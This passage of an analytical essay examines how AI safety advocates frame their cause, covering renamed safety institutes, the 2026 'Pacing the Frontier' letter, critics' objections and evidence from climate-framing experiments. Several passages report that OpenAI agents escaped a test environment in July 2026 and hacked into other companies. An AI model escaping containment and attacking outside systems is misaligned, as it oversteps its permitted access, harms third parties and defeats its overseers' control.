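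If officials accept the language of security, they may also adopt the habits that go with it, such as telling outside experts that the relevant facts are secret and removing decisions from public scrutiny. Leicht also fears that military competition would encourage developers to cut corners. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that military standards for acceptable risk can set precedents for civilian systems, and warns that this could weaken safety thresholds.

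Another of Leicht's readers pointed to research on the American scientists who sought a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s. The scientists acted from moral concern but found they had to uphold the nuclear deterrent to have any influence. An AI safety advocate who appeals to rivalry with China may face the same problem, since that rivalry is one of the main arguments against slowing down.

Leicht is more favourable to the security frame in his later essay, *Locked Down*. He accepts that AI poses real security risks that governments should take seriously, and he wants to limit the damage by dividing power between intelligence and civilian agencies, and between the executive and the legislature.

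### What changed when the institutes and summits changed names

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the institute had focused on security from the start.

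But the same announcement did change the institute's work. It created a team to study criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek pointed out that when the institute began in November 2023, its stated goal was to explore all the risks, including social harms.

The government still recognised the risk of losing control of AI after the change. Ten days later, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), it told Parliament that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. The narrower name was therefore a considerable loss for people who worry about discrimination but not for people who fear extinction. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to the turn towards defence for a different reason, arguing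 that advanced models have security flaws, so using them in national security can create the kind of threat the institute is supposed to prevent.

The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Advocates who hope the word "security" will protect them from suspicion should find this discouraging.

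CAISI kept the job of testing models and developing voluntary standards. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie welcomed this as the continuation of the institute's core mission "under a new name". But the Commerce Department also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The day after the announcement, Paulo Carvao (2025) wrote that the commitment to standards continued but the emphasis had shifted from safety to "secure innovation".

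CAISI's instructions tell it to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons. It is much harder to demonstrate that a model nobody has built yet would escape human control than that a model helps someone break into a computer network, so an official could use the word "demonstrable" to exclude the danger that most worries people who fear extinction. But CAISI still has evaluators and working relationships with the companies, and a later government could widen its instructions more easily than it could build a new agency.

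The international AI summits dropped "safety" from their names. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Leicht credits the first summit and its successor in Seoul with international commitments and a comprehensive scientific report. He wrote that by the Paris summit governments were competing for advantage, and that Vice President Vance used his remarks there to disavow safety as the headline term.

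The new names probably didn't cause this change, since governments that had lost interest in safety had reason to choose names without the word. Some of the earlier work continued. The 2025 edition of the scientific report still had "safety" in its title, and the British government cited the report when explaining the mission of its newly renamed institute.

### "Pace" instead of "pause"

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people signed, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Unlike the March 2023 letter, this one didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

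In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes much of the open letter's support to careful wording. The letter distinguished preparing to intervene from intervening, replaced "pause" and "shutdown" with "pace", and left the threat of extinction vague. People who disagreed about what should happen next could therefore sign the same text. One OpenAI employee signed while saying "I'm not in favor of stopping", and another, Micah Carroll, signed because the world might soon want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

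The letter also succeeded for reasons besides its wording. Its request, for tools, was modest, and it came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident had rattled even Sam Altman, who then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Most employees did not sign the letter, however. By one count, signatories made up about 10% of staff at Anthropic but only 4% across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together.

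Soares called "pace" a "weasel-word" and thought the letter should have said that society may need the option to stop. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this way about its safety. Mowshowitz would also have liked a stronger letter, but replied that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Soares has the better argument if the letter's purpose is to teach the public how bad the danger is, and Mowshowitz does if it is to show officials that people inside rival companies agree.

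Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adopted the word "pacing" in September. He defined it as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm that they have, and wrote that it "does not mean halting" training. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. On this account, the new word reflects a change in the technology as well as in tactics.

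Opponents soon responded to the new wording. By mid-September, China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes harm more likely but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. This is much like the "moat" accusation against the signatories of 2023, so dropping the word "pause" had not prevented that criticism.

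The vagueness that attracted signatures also makes "pace" hard to defend. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means", so opponents can accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that no policy would deliver. Pacing could mean limiting the computing power used for research, requiring models to pass safety tests before development continues, or capping how much progress companies may make in a given time. The word appeals even to people who want AI to advance quickly, such as Venkatesh Rao (2026), who summed up his position in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

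Amodei (2026) was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlined legislation that included outside testing and a limit on how fast AI could improve itself. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The government could also block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

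In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) welcomed the waiting period as a first step, though he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. He estimated the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic had promised to try a 14-day version, which would cause a delay of about two weeks if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress. Pausing a single large training run for six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. By these estimates, which Lifland considers highly uncertain, a measure that people would call a pause could slow AI less than one they would call pacing.

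## The case that the alarm does not deserve belief

Advocates who lead with extinction, jobs or security all think the danger is real but disagree about how to describe it, while many critics doubt that it is real.

Some of these critics defend the AI industry, including David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. They regard the warnings as speculation that could stifle a useful technology. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Other critics distrust the industry. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the philosopher Émile Torres and AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, think talk of superintelligence flatters AI companies and distracts from the harm they already do. The two groups have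 very different politics but make some nearly identical accusations.

### Probabilities without frequencies

In September 2026 Huang said there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030 (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026). A few days later the podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10–20% chance of causing societal collapse. Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" and added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Scribner points out in *Enough predictions* (2026) that Hinton largely agrees. Hinton had told CNN in August that such estimates were a "wild guess".

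AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* develops this objection. Expected value calculations work best with observed frequencies, such as the results of many coin flips. Nobody can observe a series of AI catastrophes, so a survey of AI researchers collects personal judgements, and expressing them as percentages makes them look like measurements.

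This is a good reason to distrust anyone's exact figure, including Huang's zero, but it doesn't make the danger safe to ignore. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a Nature editorial that had called existential risk narratives "not constructive", appeals to a basic rule of risk management. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it.

AlgorithmWatch also distrusts this sort of reasoning. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. On this view, even a 1% chance of extinction can outweigh any harm to people alive now, because it threatens an almost endless number of future generations. AlgorithmWatch objects that this lets someone dismiss human rights as a rounding error. But the case for a warning about AI doesn't have to rely on future generations, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people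 amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people who already exist. Whether 1% is a reasonable guess is still in dispute, and that depends on facts about AI.

Huang is reassured because he sees AI as software with an objective and no will of its own, which engineers can make safe by isolating and testing it. 董, in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* ("Jensen Huang: AI doom talk goes too far, and engineering can solve safety"), reports him saying that Nvidia puts 80% of its chip research resources into verification, whereas AI laboratories put about 80% into making models more capable. Huang thinks the laboratories should gradually reverse that ratio. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he also supports auditors and thinks a laboratory that can't control a model shouldn't release it.

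Most AI safety advocates would be delighted if laboratories did all this. But withholding a model protects the public only if the model is harmless before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies, so isolation, the engineering solution, had failed. Huang could answer that engineers learn from failures, but people who fear superintelligence think a failure by a sufficiently capable system might leave no one alive to learn from it.

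### The record of earlier warnings

Huang also says that the doomers' track record is "literally horrible". Critics often make the same charge of false alarms about warnings over technology in general. The investor Sarah Guo, for instance, has said that people thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

Most past fears about new technology were of disasters smaller than extinction. Victorian doctors wrongly speculated that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires, which did kill people. Some people did fear in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, but physicists examined the idea and explained why the machine was safe. AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI. Experts also worried about the millennium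 bug, but they spent years fixing it, so the uneventful New Year of 2000 doesn't show that they were wrong to worry.

Critics' stronger precedents are failed predictions of famine and collapse. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and the peak oil doomers expected industrial civilisation to collapse. Both started from real trends but underestimated how well people would adapt. The argument that AI could kill everyone also has many steps, so these failures are a fair reason to be cautious about its conclusion, though they can't show which step is wrong.

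The best-known failed prediction in AI is Hinton's. He said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did, yet hospitals still employ them. In The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), the software engineer Bryan Cantrill argues that Hinton went wrong because he didn't know what else radiologists do. Cantrill thinks Hinton is exceeding his expertise again when he talks about the end of humanity. This is a sensible warning against deferring to Hinton on extinction, which would depend on biology, infrastructure and politics as well as software. The warning has less force when he discusses whether developers can control neural networks, a subject much closer to his own.

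AI companies and campaigners have also raised alarms that now look excessive. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than ChatGPT, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10^23 computing operations, although Meta's freely available Llama 2 had already been trained with more than that.

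Neither of these was a failed prediction of extinction. OpenAI was worried about things like spam and fake news, and a proposal to regulate a model is a precaution, which can be excessive without being a forecast. The March 2023 letter wasn't a prediction that the next model would cause a catastrophe, either. But many listeners won't remember this distinction. If advocates demand emergency measures at one level of capability and nothing terrible happens when companies pass it, people have some reason to discount the next demand.

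Forecasts with dates should be easier to judge, but few of those dates have passed. Hinton estimated in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong until 2043. Nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of extinction, so any list of past extinction forecasts will contain only wrong ones.

A better test is whether the argument predicts smaller events correctly. Advocates had long said that capable systems would get around the controls on them, and critics had often dismissed this as science fiction. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) treats executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection but still considers the public's grim mood understandable after the July hacking. That incident confirms one step of the argument, but it does not come close to showing that AI could kill everyone.

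### Warnings as advertising

Gebru thinks AI is dangerous mainly because it doesn't work well. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she complains that instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", executives market them as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) explains that this could attract money because a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity is also worth a massive share of society's resources. Serazio (2026) made much the same argument in the business press, in Fortune's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

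Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence that warnings about extinction increase investment and found none. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also note that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter, so the team isn't neutral, but anyone can check its reasoning.

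The warnings also probably did not begin as advertising. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Dario Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres draws a different lesson from the same period. In 2010, Demis Hassabis spoke at a conference that Yudkowsky had co-founded with Peter Thiel. Hassabis then asked Thiel for money, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million to start DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety work, invested early in DeepMind and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Torres compares these people to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then says, "The only way to avoid drowning is to make me captain."

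Torres's history is a serious criticism of the movement's judgement and gives governments a reason to seek advice elsewhere. But it also undermines the claim that the warnings are a sales pitch. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, when the company was a year old.

In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepts that insiders mean what they say but sees no reason for anyone else to believe them. A sincere warning can still be wrong, and it can also work as advertising if investors hear it as a promise. An experiment could test the advertising effect by showing investors the same company with and without a warning from its chief executive.

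Gebru's description of AI as faulty is also more compatible with the alarm than it sounds. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without being asked is both unreliable and capable enough to do damage. People who fear loss of control worry about this combination.

### Distraction from present harms

Gebru, AlgorithmWatch and many others argue that focusing on extinction takes attention away from problems such as discrimination and misinformation. Huang also uses the word "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*), but he is not asking for more attention to AI's present harms.

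Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw individual readers' attention away from the harms AI already causes. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

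Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated outcomes of AI on measures such as likelihood within ten years and size of impact.

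The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants still rated as more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it.

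This is good evidence that people can worry about two things at once. Barrett saw the same at a meeting with a congresswoman in New Jersey, where his neighbours asked about both data centres and machines that improve themselves. But a survey participant can rate both dangers a nine, while a legislative committee with limited time has to choose between them. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of public debate about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, not the whole debate. A one-off survey can't show what foundations would have funded, or what legislators would have discussed, if nobody had raised the alarm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, reaches the same conclusion about its limits.

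Other evidence about institutions is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risk. If talk of extinction had dominated legislation there, he would presumably have done the opposite. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's research institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, so its support grew during the first wave of alarm. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to classify the AI risks in news coverage and found that existential risks made up only 3.5% of the total.

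Critics have a better case about the agendas of particular institutions than about public opinion. Three of the four roundtables about risk at Britain's 2023 summit dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The British institute later ruled out a focus on bias, and AI companies' safety policies barely mention discrimination. These facts fit the critics' account but don't prove that attention to extinction pushed the other subjects out, since a government may have its own reasons for dropping bias.

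### Rules that suit the biggest firms

Regulatory capture can happen even when a danger is real. A rule that costs a large company a small part of its revenue may ruin a start-up, so large companies sometimes welcome rules. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen compared support for AI regulation to support for Prohibition, which Baptists wanted because they thought alcohol was harmful and bootleggers wanted because it removed their legal competitors. He cast sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists and executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. He suggested that people whose employers pay them to spread alarm are bootleggers too.

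AlgorithmWatch, which has little else in common with Andreessen, provides some evidence about funding. It reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme also placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

Money helps explain why politicians hear a view, but not why people outside the network hold it. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. The risk estimates are still guesses, but a plot by a few companies would not easily produce these responses.

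Sacks asks why companies that want to slow down don't just slow down. Bolt (2026) took this as proof that they were bluffing, in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies, without a system of government approvals. Huang reads the companies as "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", particularly antitrust and product liability law. Gebru likewise accuses them of lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws".

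The companies have a reasonable answer to Sacks. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer, and rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law. A sincere company would therefore ask for an exemption, but a cartel would too, so the request alone doesn't show that a company is sincere.

The details of a proposal are more revealing. An exemption that covers only safety measures and is supervised by an outside regulator would be of limited use to a cartel, but one that also shielded companies from lawsuits would justify Huang's suspicion. Many people who worry about regulatory capture want stricter rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for thinking that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. An advocate who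 fears extinction can agree with him on both points.

### When a motive is evidence

Bootleggers profited from Prohibition, but that didn't make alcohol harmless. Still, a speaker's motive affects how much a listener should learn from hearing them make a claim.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the head of a chip company would deny that AI is dangerous, whether or not it was. A listener learns nothing from the denial. Suppose also that one employee in ten would give up a fortune to raise the alarm if the danger were real, and one in a hundred if it weren't. An alarm from such an employee multiplies the odds of danger by ten, so a listener who had put the chance of danger at 1% should raise it to about 9%.

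These numbers are invented, but the cases resemble real ones. Nvidia sells the chips AI companies need, and Masnick (2026) points out that Andreessen has been on Meta's board for years. Amodei and Sam Altman also have obvious interests in how governments regulate AI. By contrast, Alexander describes how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. But a sacrifice is better evidence that someone is sincere than that they are right. If Karpf is right that many insiders sincerely believe something false, "one in a hundred" is much too low, and the listener should adjust their belief less.

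Motive therefore matters most when people have to take a speaker's word for something, as when an executive describes an unreleased model that nobody outside the company has tested, and much less when the evidence is public. Anyone can assess Huang's argument about isolation by looking at what happened in July, without considering his wealth.

### What better wording can fix

Advocates could meet some of these criticisms by changing how they speak. They can admit that a percentage is a guess, or leave it out. They can also say whether a proposal is a precaution or a prediction, so that nobody later counts a precaution as a failed prediction. AlgorithmWatch complains that people talk about superintelligence as if it were inevitable, and Barrett complains that executives talk like passive witnesses to a danger they are creating. Advocates can answer both by naming the companies that are choosing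 to build superintelligence. Those who care about present harms can also say so, since Hoes and Gilardi give them little reason to fear that one concern will drive out the other.

Complaints about money and power call for changes in conduct. For example, a campaign group can publish a list of its donors and support rules that its industry allies dislike.

Other criticisms are about AI itself. Huang and Hinton disagree about whether engineers can keep control of systems far more capable than today's, and Gebru doubts that present systems are nearly as powerful as their makers claim. Only evidence about the systems can settle these disputes, and if the critics are right, better wording would make a false alarm more convincing.

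## Do labels change how a message is received? Evidence from environmentalism

Wording might affect how many people believe a true warning, or how many join the people giving it. Environmentalists have argued about names for much longer than AI safety advocates have, and psychologists have tested several of those names in experiments. The names include some for people, such as "environmentalist" and "alarmist", and some for the problem, such as "global warming" and "climate crisis".

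### The decline of "environmentalist"

In 1991, 78% of Americans told Gallup they considered themselves environmentalists. By 2021, only 41% did (Kibele, Rosa and Obaidi, 2023, *How different types of environmentalists are perceived*).

Most of the Americans who stopped calling themselves environmentalists did so before talk of a climate "crisis" surged. That timing doesn't fit very well with the explanation given by the movement's opponents, as in the line "Fearmongering seems to be backfiring" from Reason's *Less than Half of Americans Identify as "Environmentalists," Says New Poll*. Gallup found that much of the fall took place between the mid-1990s and 2000, when the share who identified as environmentalists reached 47%. It then took 16 years to fall another five points. *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene* dates the surges in "crisis" talk to 2006, when Al Gore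 released *An Inconvenient Truth*, and to the years after 2017.

Party politics explains some of the decline. The Washington Times (2016) reported that 27% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats considered themselves environmentalists. But the gap became large only in the late 1990s, after the decline had begun, and the share among Democrats also fell by about 30 points over three decades. Gallup suggests that the word may have become less familiar or changed in meaning.

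Gallup found no consistent trend in Americans' concern about the environment, which should have fallen if people had dropped the label because they no longer believed the message. They became more worried about global warming and less worried about several kinds of pollution, some of which had presumably decreased. In a more recent Gallup poll described by the Miami Herald, 63% said the government was doing too little to protect the environment, the highest figure since Gallup first asked in 1992.

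Many people who support the environmental movement don't call themselves environmentalists. In 2017, 62% of Americans told Gallup that they were either active in the movement (17%) or sympathetic but not active (45%). Only 42% had called themselves environmentalists the year before. Unless opinion had shifted a great deal in a year, about a third of the movement's participants and sympathisers did not identify as environmentalists.

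The movement's reputation seems to have followed a different course from the popularity of its name. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who thought the movement had done more good than harm fell from 75% in 2000 to 62% in 2010, while the share who considered themselves environmentalists was fairly stable. A campaigner who judged the movement's reputation by how many people called themselves environmentalists would have worried too much in the 1990s and too little in the 2000s.

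A different name might attract more people to a movement. A pollster told Newsweek that 10 to 15 percent more people say yes when asked whether they are a "conservationist" than when asked whether they are an "environmentalist". But the words don't mean quite the same thing. A hunter who wants to protect wetlands can be a conservationist and oppose limits on carbon emissions, so a group that campaigns for those limits might gain members who oppose them if it adopted the more popular name. AI safety advocates who call their cause "AI security" take a similar risk.

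### From "global warming" to "climate crisis"

In 2002 the Republican consultant Frank Luntz wrote a memo advising conservatives to say "climate change" instead of "global warming". He thought "climate change" was "less frightening", while "global warming" had "catastrophic connotations". The milder term was already in use, since governments had set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, but people sometimes credit Luntz with inventing it. Young (2025), for example, writes in *Calling it the ‘climate crisis’ doesn’t spur more action* that a Bush adviser coined it in 2002. Scientists preferred the term for a different reason, because it covers floods, winds and oceans as well as temperature.

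Luntz chose the name "climate change" to make the problem less frightening, but it may also have made the problem easier to believe in. *“Global Warming” or “Climate Change”?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) reports a 2009 survey of 2,267 Americans. Each person was asked whether the phenomenon had been happening over the past 100 years, in a question randomly worded to use either "global warming" or "climate change". Overall, 67.7% believed in global warming and 74.0% in climate change. Republicans accounted for most of the difference, since 44.0% of them believed in global warming and 60.2% in climate change. Among Democrats, the figures were 86.9% and 86.4%.

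Psychologists often express such results as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On Schuldt and colleagues' seven-point scale, the effect of the name is about 0.14 for the whole sample and 0.35 for Republicans.

However, the two questions differed in more than the label. One asked whether the world's temperature had been "going up" and the other whether it had been "changing". A Republican who thought that temperatures rise and fall naturally could say no to the first and yes to the second without contradiction, so some of the effect may come from what was asked rather than the label.

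By 2010 conservatives were no longer following Luntz's advice. Schuldt and colleagues searched the websites of 26 American think tanks and found that nine of the 12 conservative ones used "global warming" on more pages than "climate change", while ten of the 14 liberal ones did the opposite. The researchers suspect that conservatives had found "global warming" easier to discredit, because any cold day seems to contradict it. Page counts can't show why the think tanks chose their terms, but the explanation is plausible. When a name implies a specific prediction, opponents can use it to discredit a cause if the prediction appears to fail, as David Sacks did with "doomer" when GPT-5 disappointed people.

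Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Soutter and Mõttus (2020) found that the name made no difference to belief among people in the United States, Britain or Australia. In a 2021 telephone experiment in 30 European countries, belief in "climate change" was higher than belief in "global warming", but the name didn't affect how worried people were, and left-wing and right-wing voters reacted in much the same way.

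Many activists and some journalists thought both names were too weak. The Guardian, which considered "climate change" "too passive and gentle", began to favour "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" in 2019. Grist, an environmental news site, cites a report that use of "climate crisis" rose 20-fold between 2018 and 2021, and use of "climate emergency" rose 76-fold.

*Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) tested whether stronger terms than "climate change" have more effect on readers. In the study, 2,333 people read fake tweets styled as Associated Press news. Some saw tweets about the effects of climate change, some about action against it and some about both. Within each group, different people saw the term "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". According to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021), the choice of term had no effect on fear,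 hope, belief that people could solve the problem together, support for policies or intentions to take political action. "Climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy. The subject of the tweets mattered more than the term. Tweets about effects increased fear and weakened people's belief that action could help, according to the New Statesman (2021).

Danielle Goldwert and colleagues tested several terms for climate change, including "global heating" and "carbon pollution", on 6,132 people in 63 countries. About three-quarters of participants were willing to act against climate change whichever term they read. A second experiment, with 1,601 Americans, added "global boiling", and the choice of term again made no difference to willingness to act, concern or support for policies such as a carbon tax.

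A new term can raise less concern than the one it replaces. Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024), in *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?*, randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to one of five terms. Grist reports that about 70% were concerned about "climate change" and "global warming", 65% about "climate crisis" and "climate emergency", and 48% about "climate justice". The newer terms didn't increase people's sense of urgency either. Willingness to support climate policies or eat less red meat varied less but was also lowest for "climate justice".

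Bruine de Bruin and colleagues attribute this mainly to familiarity, and recommend that campaigners stick to terms people know. By that standard, "AI existential safety" is a poor name for a public campaign, and "AI notkilleveryoneism" is a worse one. But familiarity can't fully explain the result for "climate justice". That term also raises the question of who owes what to whom, and people can be concerned about the climate without being concerned about that.

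Unfamiliar terms can also become familiar. *Talking about Climate Change and Global Warming* found that "global warming" was better known at first, and that the public picked up "climate change" as the press used it more. An advocate who always chose the most familiar term in the latest survey would never have adopted "climate change". None of these experiments can test the effect of hearing a new term for ten years, and Feldman and Hart say that long exposure to "crisis" might build support or make some people disengage.

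Campaigners may also choose a word for reasons other than persuasion. In response to the null results, Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025) suggested moral, historical and even legal reasons to choose the word carefully, since precision matters in journalism, policy and law. That is a good argument for "crisis" if the word is accurate, but it isn't evidence that the word persuades. Advocates who insist on "extinction" because it is what they believe, as Soares does, need other evidence if they also want to claim that it persuades people.

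### When the label belongs to the speaker

"Doomer" is a label for a person, so experiments on names for a problem are only indirect evidence about the label's effect. People may judge a warning differently when they dislike the sort of person who gives it.

Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013) found in *The Ironic Impact of Activists* that people have low opinions of activists. According to Pacific Standard's *Environmentalism?*, the researchers asked 228 Americans for the typical traits of environmentalists and feminists. The most common answers included "tree-hugger" and "hippie" for environmentalists and "man-hating" and "unhygienic" for feminists. In another study, 62 undergraduates were less interested in befriending an activist who staged protest rallies than one who raised money or organised social events.

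The researchers then tested whether the stereotype weakens the message. They gave 140 Americans the same article about climate change and the need to live sustainably, with one of three profiles of its writer. One writer held rallies outside chemical research laboratories, another organised social events to raise money for environmental groups, and the third profile didn't mention activism. People who read about the writer who held rallies were less motivated to recycle or take other environmental action. *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014) reports that they saw him as militant and eccentric and did not want to associate with him, and that these two reactions statistically accounted for their lower motivation. A similar experiment with a feminist writer had a similar result.

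Bashir and colleagues thus found that the description of the writer affected readers' willingness to join in, even though the article stayed the same. But they did not isolate the word "environmentalist". Readers were put off when the writer was described as an activist involved in rallies, but not when he was described as one who raised funds, so the experiment is closer to the research on radical tactics than to a test of a label. For an AI researcher called a "doomer", the useful question is whether the word alone makes listeners imagine the equivalent of the activist at the rallies.

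Bashir and colleagues concluded that advocates should defy the stereotype by being pleasant and approachable. Kibele and colleagues found that defying the stereotype doesn't always help. They asked 678 Americans to rate fictional environmentalists whose sex, job, ethnicity, politics and behaviour varied at random. Participants identified most with women, cleaners, and people who kept to private behaviour such as recycling. Other departures from the stereotype improved impressions only when the environmentalist also kept to private behaviour or worked as a cleaner. Advocates can't easily keep to private behaviour, because advocacy is public. But a movement can choose who speaks for it, and a cleaner who worries about AI might get a better hearing than another researcher.

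Hostile news coverage is a closer parallel to the label "doomer", since both change how activists are described, not what they do. In *Do Words Matter?*, Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) had 1,907 people in Britain earn up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers. Participants then read a short news report about climate activists, in either a neutral or a negative tone, and decided how much of their earnings to give to a climate charity.

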